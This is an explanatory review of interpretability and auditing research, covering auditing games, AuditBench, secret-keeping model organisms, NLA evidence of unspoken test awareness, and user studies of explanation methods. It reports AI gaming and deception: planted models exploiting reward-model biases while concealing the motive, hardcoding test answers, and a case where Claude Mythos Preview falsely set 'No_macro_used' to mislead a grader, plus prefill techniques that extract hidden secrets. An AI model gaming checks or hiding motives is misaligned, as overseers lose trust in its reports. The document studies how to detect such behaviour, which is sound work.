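Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that inside access helps. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits, using about 24,000 examples of each model's behaviour. Each model learned from its own behaviour in one version of the experiment and from the other model's in another. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. An earlier study by Li and colleagues found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves in tests with planted hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

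They also gave the models' own explanations to five predictors of varying ability. At first, these explanations did not improve predictions. After the models were trained on CHIVE's explanations, their own explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The results may differ from those of the more favourable paper because the tasks differ. That paper asked models to explain classifications of tabular data, while CHIVE looks for unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations.

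### When nobody can run the experiment

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that no one needs a tool to answer CHIVE's questions, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and count the replies. They excluded steering and activation patching because these would come close to running that experiment, so the results apply only to tools that read a model's internals without changing them. It is also unclear how much a perfect tool could have helped, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

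White-box tools matter more when no simple prompt edit can settle the question, for example when a model may have suspected it was being tested without saying so. CHIVE is only indirect evidence about such cases because Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours with concrete causes that a prompt edit could isolate. These behaviours may be the easiest to understand from the transcript.

They also tested only tools that read activations. In Pando, such tools didn't help either, but gradients did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, or that current tools may fail to extract it. Testing RelP on CHIVE's edits would help distinguish these possibilities, because gradients depend on the weights that connect a model's activations to its output.

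## Does inside access help auditors find hidden behaviour?

CHIVE's predictors started from behaviour that somebody had already noticed. An auditor often has to find the behaviour first, in a model that may deny it when asked. Researchers study this problem with model organisms, which are models they train to have a known behaviour. In an auditing game, they give such a model to people or AI agents who don't know the behaviour, and count how often the auditors find it.

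### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of people to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motive was to get high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, a second model that scores a chat model's replies during training. This version of Claude had learned from invented research documents that reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to replies that send users to a doctor. It acted on 47 of these biases and concealed the reason, so the teams had to trace dozens of odd habits to a single motive.

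*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which three of four teams found the model's hidden behaviour. The teams had several techniques available, and one that worked was inspecting the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active in the model (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*).

This apparent success for inside access depended heavily on the training data. According to Anthropic, auditors won the earlier games by using interpretability tools to trace the odd habits back to the data that had caused them. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search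 for incriminating text. An auditor with the model's weights but not its training data would not have had this help.

Another 2025 game used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and there black-box access was not enough to identify them.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared inside and outside methods on three kinds of model that use a secret but deny having it.

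| Secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| The word "gold", "moon" or "flag" | Gives hints about the word | The word, in one guess |
| An instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, such as to reply in Polish | Follows the instruction | The instruction, in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that fits it | Male or female, in one guess |

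The auditor was a small language model told what kind of secret to look for. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool. When the exchange was an ordinary conversation, the logit lens and SAEs raised its success rate in most settings. The same tools did not help when Cywiński and colleagues applied them to the original models, so they were picking up the secret itself. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

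When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the best methods did not use the model's internals. Prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is" and having the model write the user's next message instead of its own each gave success rates above 90% for the instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also helped with these two secrets, but less. A model can refuse a question without using its secret, so its activations often don't contain the secret at that moment.

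Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

Prefilling had an advantage in the comparison because it produced a new reply designed to draw out the secret, while the logit lens and SAEs read activations from an exchange that might contain only a refusal. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that an auditor might have found the secrets through a longer conversation, without any special method.

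### AuditBench

AuditBench, published in 2026, tests auditors on more varied behaviour and lets them hold long conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hardcodes answers to programming tests and presents them as complete solutions.

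There are four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, one model resists questioning more strongly than the other.

The auditor was an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each configuration, so every overall figure below comes from 896 runs.

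| What the agent had besides chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that holds test conversations with a model | Black-box | 30.9% |
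| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results together. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. An outside auditor who gives up after a few clever prompts may therefore miss most of what outside access can provide.

Honesty steering changes the activations by adding a direction that separates honest replies from dishonest ones. It was harmful overall, but the other white-box tools had more mixed results. The next table compares the average of all five white-box tools with chat alone.

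| How the model learned its behaviour | Resistance to questioning | White-box tools compared with chat alone | Text completion with a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Nearly equal, at about 34% | A modest gain |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

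Honesty steering lowered the average in the top row. It scored 11 points below chat on those models, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. The strongest were activation oracles and a steering vector based on prefills that draw out confessions, each of which beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

Text completion probably did so well in the top two rows because those models were trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour, and raw text completion can produce more documents of the same kind. It would then be recovering training data from outside, much as the SAE may have done from inside in the 2025 game. If a behaviour arose without such documents, there would be nothing similar to recover.

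On the hardest models (bottom row), 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. No method in AuditBench solves this case, with or without access to the models' internals.

### Two behaviours that chat missed

One AuditBench model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. With the version that was trained on documents and is less resistant to questioning, the auditing agent's success depended heavily on its tools.

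| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Prefilling or text completion, with a helper model | 15 each |

The SAE showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. Following this lead, the agent asked the model about AI policy until its replies showed a bias against regulating AI in particular. This model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing their tools, so the tools might do less well on an unfamiliar model.

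In the other case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find this, but an outside method did. When the helper-model tool had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

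### Why good evidence went unused

A tool could produce accurate clues and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

Agents often underused their tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that could prefill the model's reply often began it with words the model would probably have written anyway, so this revealed nothing new. The helper model solved this problem by producing varied prompts automatically.

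Misleading output also distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and about half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As a result, they found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time following up these confessions.

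Relevant evidence did not always lead agents to the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing answers to match the tests. They made similar mistakes with outside evidence. One model grows more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as flattery.

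These failures are partly due to the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of helper may matter less as agents improve. But they had already filtered the SAE and oracle output several times because the raw output was too long and noisy to use, so a test of inside access also measures how well someone has prepared the output.

### Finding the motive without the training data

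Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model from the 2025 game to test whether an auditor could find its motive from activations alone. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents about reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without the NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA across the reply. Some explanations described the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases, and a few named the invented Oxford study. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. NLAs didn't significantly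 increase the number of habits that agents found, so they helped mainly by connecting those habits to one motive.

This result is stronger evidence for inside access than the original game because the NLA never trained on the incriminating documents. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started it from a copy of the suspect model, whose weights already reflected those documents. They also placed the NLA at the layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, an NLA's output mentioned individual biases but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

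The grading may also have helped agents with an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the earlier rules gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. The clause is reasonable for a test of inside access, but it gives these agents another way to win.

Training data remained very useful when the agent had it. When the agent had only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it usually searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. The NLA didn't help there and was almost a distraction. When the agent had data from every stage of training, it did worse because it mainly searched the later stages, where it expected the fault to be. In that case, the NLA improved the agent's success rate.

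AuditBench didn't test NLAs, and it used different models and a different agent, so the two benchmarks can't show whether an NLA would beat a helper model that writes varied prompts.

### Checking the clues about Claude Opus 4.6

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they already know what auditors should find, but a real audit has to establish the answer. For example, NLA explanations helped to trace Russian replies from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to faulty training data.

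Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's early references to Russian in two ways. Because the word "vodka" in the prompt might have explained these references, they replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the NLA named the correct language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that named languages at random would not have produced this pattern.

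The training data is the most convincing check, because anyone with access to it can see English prompts paired with replies in other languages. But it doesn't show that the NLA was needed to find the cause. Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

Another case has less independent support. In a training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used a macro anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. Nothing in its written output explained why. The NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead somebody grading the task. The false line is visible without inside access, but the evidence that the model intended to mislead comes mainly from the NLA.

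### Unspoken signs that a model recognises a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model might behave differently in real use. Researchers can check the chain of thought for signs that the model has recognised the test, but the model may not write this down. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

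To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the explanation of each token. They counted a conversation as "aware" if any explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

| Type of conversation | Share with signs of a test in the NLA explanations |
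|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming ability | 26% |
| Real use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Both of the flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing tests, so it made sense for those explanations to mention tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model's own text showed no awareness of being tested.

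Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Besides comparing tests with real use, they ran two experiments:

- They built a steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a similar prompt without that statement. On all six tests they tried, adding the vector raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
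- They had Claude rewrite the prompts for 11 tests to seem more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Together these checks make it likely that the NLA detects something related to tests, but 26% is not an estimate of how often Claude believes it is in a test. A conversation counts if any one of its 50 explanations is flagged, so the figure is sensitive to rare errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of conversations with no real signs. The rate on claude.ai suggests that errors are rarer than this, but sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would still raise the percentages.

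Recognising a dataset may also differ from suspecting that somebody is watching. One explanation was counted as showing awareness though it only described the text as consistent with the SWE-bench format.

The measure can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, it indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test less often than the model said so in writing. The 50 random tokens usually didn't include the sentence where the model voiced its suspicion, but even explanations for tokens next to that sentence didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test might also work. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model work out a new answer from the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might lie.

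### When planted behaviour is too easy to find

Most of the success rates above come from models that researchers trained to have a hidden behaviour. If this training leaves unusual traces, white-box tools may look better than they would on a fault that arose naturally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) reported such traces. They subtracted the original model's average activations from those of the altered model and used the difference as a steering vector. Szablewski and colleagues report that this was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour.

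The problem also affected the study of secret-keeping models. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three model families without adding ordinary conversations, and white-box tools then looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. For the published version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example connected with the secret.

Szablewski and colleagues studied the effect of the training method by giving small models, with about one billion parameters each, the same quirks in different ways. The models stated false facts about baking cakes, favoured Italian food or brought up submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find. They made 61 models with seven training methods and another 96 by training new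 models on the replies of models that already had a quirk.

| How the model acquired its quirk | How often an activation oracle revealed it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk worked into the developer's original training data | 10.8% |
| Copied from another model's replies, average | 16.3% |
| Copied from a model that learned from pairs of better and worse replies after its normal training | 6.0% |

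The second row is closer to how a real fault might develop, because the model picks up the quirk along with everything else it is learning at that stage. The fall from 41.1% to 10.8% suggests that tests on specially trained models can greatly overstate what an oracle would find. The task was also easier in these tests because the oracle could compare the altered model with the original. Auditors of new models often have no clean original.

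Adding unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Minder and colleagues had found that even a small amount of unrelated data reduced the traces. Rankings of the training methods also varied between quirks and between the two base models, so no simple correction lets us estimate the score on one planted quirk from the score on another.

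### When training damages the model

Planting a behaviour can also make a model unrealistically hard to audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models from Pando, the benchmark of hidden decision rules. The released models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model on chat quality. Their written reasoning was also easy to distinguish from the original's, with a naturalness score of 46.7%, where 100% means that a judge cannot tell the two apart.

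Wang and colleagues retrained the models with the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers, and restored much of what the models had lost. In one example, a released model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, which made it harder to audit than its retrained counterpart. All 80 models came from Pando's group without trained explanations, where prefilling had added almost nothing. Prefilling may therefore have failed partly because the models were damaged, and Pando may have underestimated what questioning can reveal.

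Damage can also affect white-box tools. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the Pando models whose general abilities improved most under retraining. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76), so the most realistic models are not always the hardest to read.

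Wang and colleagues then built models with a more realistic fault, bias in answers to medical questions. Some models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some favoured aggressive treatment for young patients, and some favoured low doses for Asian patients. Across 163 models, an AI auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

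Without white-box tools, the auditor tended to succeed more when the model's chain of thought mentioned the bias more often (correlation 0.79). Inside access would be most valuable when the chain of thought doesn't mention the bias, but the tools helped with some biases and not others.

The link between preserving the original model's abilities and revealing the bias also varied. A variant of the logit lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality. Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, which don't show that better abilities caused either result.

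Studying natural faults avoids the problems of planting them, but success rates can't be calculated without a complete list of the faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could confirm the cause of the Russian replies once they found the faulty data. They had no complete list of the other faults in Opus 4.6, so the share that the NLA missed is unknown.

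## Who can read these explanations, and what skill does it take?

Language models did most of the reading in the tests above. Researchers have also tested people, but mostly before 2023, using image classifiers and models that make predictions from tables of data. The results are only indirect evidence about newer tools such as NLAs, but they show how easily people misread much simpler explanations.

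### Professionals who misread charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven machine-learning professionals at a large technology company a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Six had charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a user can look at every curve. The other five had SHAP charts of a more complicated model that was about as accurate. The researchers then asked questions meant to reveal six problems, some of which they had planted in the data.

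| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| A tenth of the high earners had a false age of 38, the average age in the data | 4 |
| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 |
| The groups for weekly working hours were arbitrary | 3 |
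| One type of employer appeared under three different names | 1 |

The participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing one. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike at 38, and one participant accepted that this age had the strongest positive influence on income because the chart showed it. Another ran a statistical test on the ages, decided the result agreed with SHAP and gave the highest possible confidence rating.

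Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but were about as willing to deploy it as people who saw the real charts. Overall, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness.

The survey participants read GAM charts more accurately than SHAP charts and with less mental effort. The two sets of charts described different models, so Shapley values may not be the only reason the SHAP charts were harder to read. Some participants in the first study trusted SHAP because it was popular, and one reasoned that a public tool "must be doing something right". People with more experience were less likely to accept the scrambled charts. Everyone had access to a tutorial, but few could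 accurately describe what the charts showed.

### Predicting a model with and without an explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted income from a table of personal facts. In the main test, each student did the following:

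1. Study 16 examples with the model's answers.
2. Predict the model's answers to new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the answers to the new inputs again, without seeing explanations for them.

In a second test, the students predicted how the model would respond to an edited input. Half of the test cases were ones the model got wrong, so a student couldn't do well just by knowing the right answer.

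The students used LIME, if-then rules, a series of edits that ends by changing the model's answer, comparisons with a typical example, or a combination of all four. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, from an average of about 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. Comparisons with a typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. No other method gave a clear gain.

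Even these two gains need replication. Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons by type of data and another ten by type of test. If no method worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. The students also made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice may have contributed to the gains.

The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. They rated the combination of methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy. A developer who asks users whether they like an explanation therefore learns little about whether they understand the model.

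*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided the practice problem by showing each person only one type of explanation. The study recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed its checks. Participants studied an image classifier's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers to new images without any heatmap. A control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier.

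The table shows accuracy in the last of three sessions. The last column uses the method that scored highest across all three sessions, or one of two that tied for highest.

| Task | No heatmap | Irrelevant heatmap | Best heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, where the classifier relied on the background | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% (Grad-CAM) |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% (SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) |
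| Kit fox or red fox, where the classifier made many mistakes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 58.2% (plain gradients) |

Heatmaps helped a lot when the classifier relied on something a person could recognise at once, such as snow behind a wolf, but they didn't help with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image matters, but not which features of that part. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier relied on their shape, size or colour. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

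A standard automatic test of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the classifier's score falls, did not predict how useful a method was to people either. If anything, the methods that did best on this test helped people slightly less.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these problems disappear when a model is simple enough to read, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a formula that used either two or eight facts about the flat. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in every version.

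People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice significantly more closely, even though its estimates were better than theirs. People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting large overestimates for unusual flats, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference nearly vanished when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual flats, so the formula had probably distracted people from them. In another experiment, participants who could see a formula corrected its mistakes better when they had made their own estimate first. This suggests that readers of any explanation could benefit from writing down a prediction first.

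### When methods disagree

Different methods may give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods, and 21 had encountered this problem. The data scientists cared most about whether two explanations named the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

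Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, of which the simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

If one method's top three inputs are income, savings and age, and another's are income, savings and postcode, their agreement is 2/3. In experiments on real datasets, popular methods often disagreed by these measures.

They then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a model of COMPAS risk scores and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants who had KernelSHAP as an option chose it 66.7% of the time. They chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by its gradient, 7% of the time. Participants often explained their choices by citing a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, or a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

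Fourteen participants had met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two measured which explanation fitted the model better. Krishna and colleagues' figure of 86% for people without a principled approach therefore means 12 of these 14 people.

Many disagreements between methods arise because they measure different things. Even a single method, such as integrated gradients, can give different results for different baselines. The user has to decide which comparison matters, and can't settle that by choosing the method with the best reputation.

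*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This might make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, both remove inputs, so both can be wrong about an input whose meaning changes when its neighbours are removed. When two methods meant to answer the same question disagree, changing the input and querying the model is usually a better test than running a third method.

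### How people read explanations of language models

Recent experiments on people are scarcer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and predicted how it would answer variations on them. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" They predicted first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

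The explanations made the volunteers more accurate. Language models that did the same task also improved, a weaker one by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. The stronger model could already predict many of the answers, so readers who know a subject well may also gain less. The experiment doesn't show how much of the volunteers' gain came from learning about the model being explained rather than from facts in the explanation that would have helped with any model.

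No published experiment appears to measure whether people predict a language model's behavior better after reading its SAE features, an attribution graph or NLA text. The closest evidence is the 2025 auditing game, which did not isolate how well the human teams understood the SAE features they used.

Many researchers now replace human readers with language models because user studies are slow and expensive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends a similar substitution by citing a positive correlation with people's judgments of how useful explanations are. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives reasons for caution. In its experiments, a language model had to predict a text classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always predicting the correct label would score 50%.

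Given only a task description and the class names, the language model scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so, it must have made the same mistake as the classifier in at least 40% of the cases the classifier got wrong. Adding explanations changed its predictions very little. In a test on professional biographies, one method presented words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist", while another presented "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Both scored 71.2%, although a reader would learn much more from the second explanation about what a dentist's biography looks like.

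When neutral labels such as "Class_0" replaced the class names, the best-scoring "explanation" revealed which class each label stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked. High scores from automated readers therefore can't establish that an explanation would help a person.

### What each method demands

The table lists what each family of methods requires of a user. Nobody seems to have measured how long the results take to read, except for attribution graphs, so the last column describes how much there is to read.

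| Method | Statistics | Programming | Knowledge of model architecture | Computing | Extra trained model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning a model and editing prompts | Comparing rates | None by hand; a script for many samples | None | Queries only | None | Dozens of replies per question |
| LIME, Shapley values, counterfactuals | Regression, correlated inputs | Basic, with existing software | None | Many queries | None, beyond LIME's simple formula | One chart or sentence per decision |
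| Gradients, integrated gradients, RelP | Slopes and baselines | Moderate | Some; more for RelP | One or a few dozen backward passes | None | One heatmap or list of scores per decision |
| Activation patching, steering | Matched comparisons, random controls | Advanced | Detailed | One run per part tested, or per steered reply | None | Thousands of effects, or many steered replies |
| Probes | Classification, tests on new data | Moderate | Enough to choose a layer | Low once the activations are saved | A small classifier | One score per text or token |
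| SAEs | Correlation, sampling of examples | None on a website; advanced to train one | Some | Low to use, high to train | The SAE | Up to about 100 features per token |
| Attribution graphs | Interpreting partial reconstructions | None on a website; advanced for new models | Detailed | Moderate to use, high to train | A transcoder | One to two hours per graph |
| Activation oracles, NLAs | Repeated sampling, calibration | None on a website; advanced to train one | Enough to choose a layer | High to train; slow to run on long texts | The oracle, or the NLA's two models | Up to a paragraph per token |

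*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic paper by Lindsey and colleagues for the estimate that a researcher can need one to two hours to annotate an attribution graph fully. Lindsey and colleagues also estimated that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every graph needed full annotation, one satisfying explanation would take four to eight hours on average. Researchers can abandon an unpromising graph early, which would lower the figure, but a beginner would probably be slower than people who helped develop the method.

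Using a method and building its tools require different skills. A person with no programming experience can read NLA text on a website, but training an NLA takes advanced programming and a lot of computing power. Someone who only reads the output still needs some statistics. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 15 of 30 replies before a prompt edit and in 12 of 30 afterwards. The rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so the edit may have had no effect.

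### Common mistakes and how to catch them

An untrained user can make a serious mistake with any of these methods, even if the software works perfectly. Most of these mistakes are easy to check for.

| Method | Typical mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a model | Treating one fluent reason as the cause of the answer | Ask many times; change the factor that the reason mentions and count the new answers |
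| LIME, Shapley values | Reading a large score as advice about what to change | Change that input and query the model; repeat with a different baseline or definition of "nearby" |
| Counterfactuals | Assuming that an input doesn't matter because the explanation omits it | Generate several counterfactuals; change the omitted input directly |
| Gradient heatmaps | Trusting a map because it outlines the right object | Compare it with a map from a network with random weights |
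| Integrated gradients | Ignoring the baseline | State the baseline and try another |
| Probes | Assuming that the model uses whatever the probe can find | Intervene on the activation; test the probe on data from another source |
| Patching and steering | Crediting the intended concept with any change in behaviour | Use a random vector of the same length; test new inputs and both directions |
| SAEs | Believing a feature's label | Write texts that should and shouldn't activate the feature; suppress it and see what changes |
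| Attribution graphs | Treating the graph as a complete map of the model | Change the features in the original model; check how much the errors and pruned parts account for |
| Activation oracles, NLAs | Treating a specific detail as a finding | Repeat the question or read nearby tokens; try the same question on a similar model without the suspected behaviour |

Each check catches only some mistakes. Repeated sampling exposes answers that vary by chance, but an oracle can also give the same wrong answer every time. An intervention gives stronger evidence of cause, but it doesn't show that the user has named the cause correctly. For example, changing an applicant's postcode may also change the distance to the nearest branch, and the model may be responding to that distance.

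All of the white-box methods also need a comparison with plain prompting, because no tool in the CHIVE experiments improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. A user who already has the conversation may credit an NLA with an insight that was obvious from the text. To avoid this, the user can write down the likely cause before opening the tool, or give the conversation to a colleague who doesn't have the tool's output. If the transcript and the tool suggest different causes, the user can test them by editing the prompt.

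### What shared tools and AI agents make easier

Most users no longer have to build these tools. In a May 2026 announcement on Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin describe a page where anyone can read explanations from Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B in a browser. Researchers can also request explanations from their own programs. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, and each request can cover up to 16 tokens. Explaining every token of a 500-token reply would take 32 requests, about a quarter of the hourly limit.

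Users can edit the assistant's message as well as their own, so they can run some checks without programming. Lin and Chanin change "cat" to "dog" in a reply and ask for an explanation of the new word. If the explanation stayed the same after such an edit, the user would have reason to doubt that it described the activation. The site also hosts SAEs, their labels and a circuit tracer. Anthropic has published code for training new NLAs.

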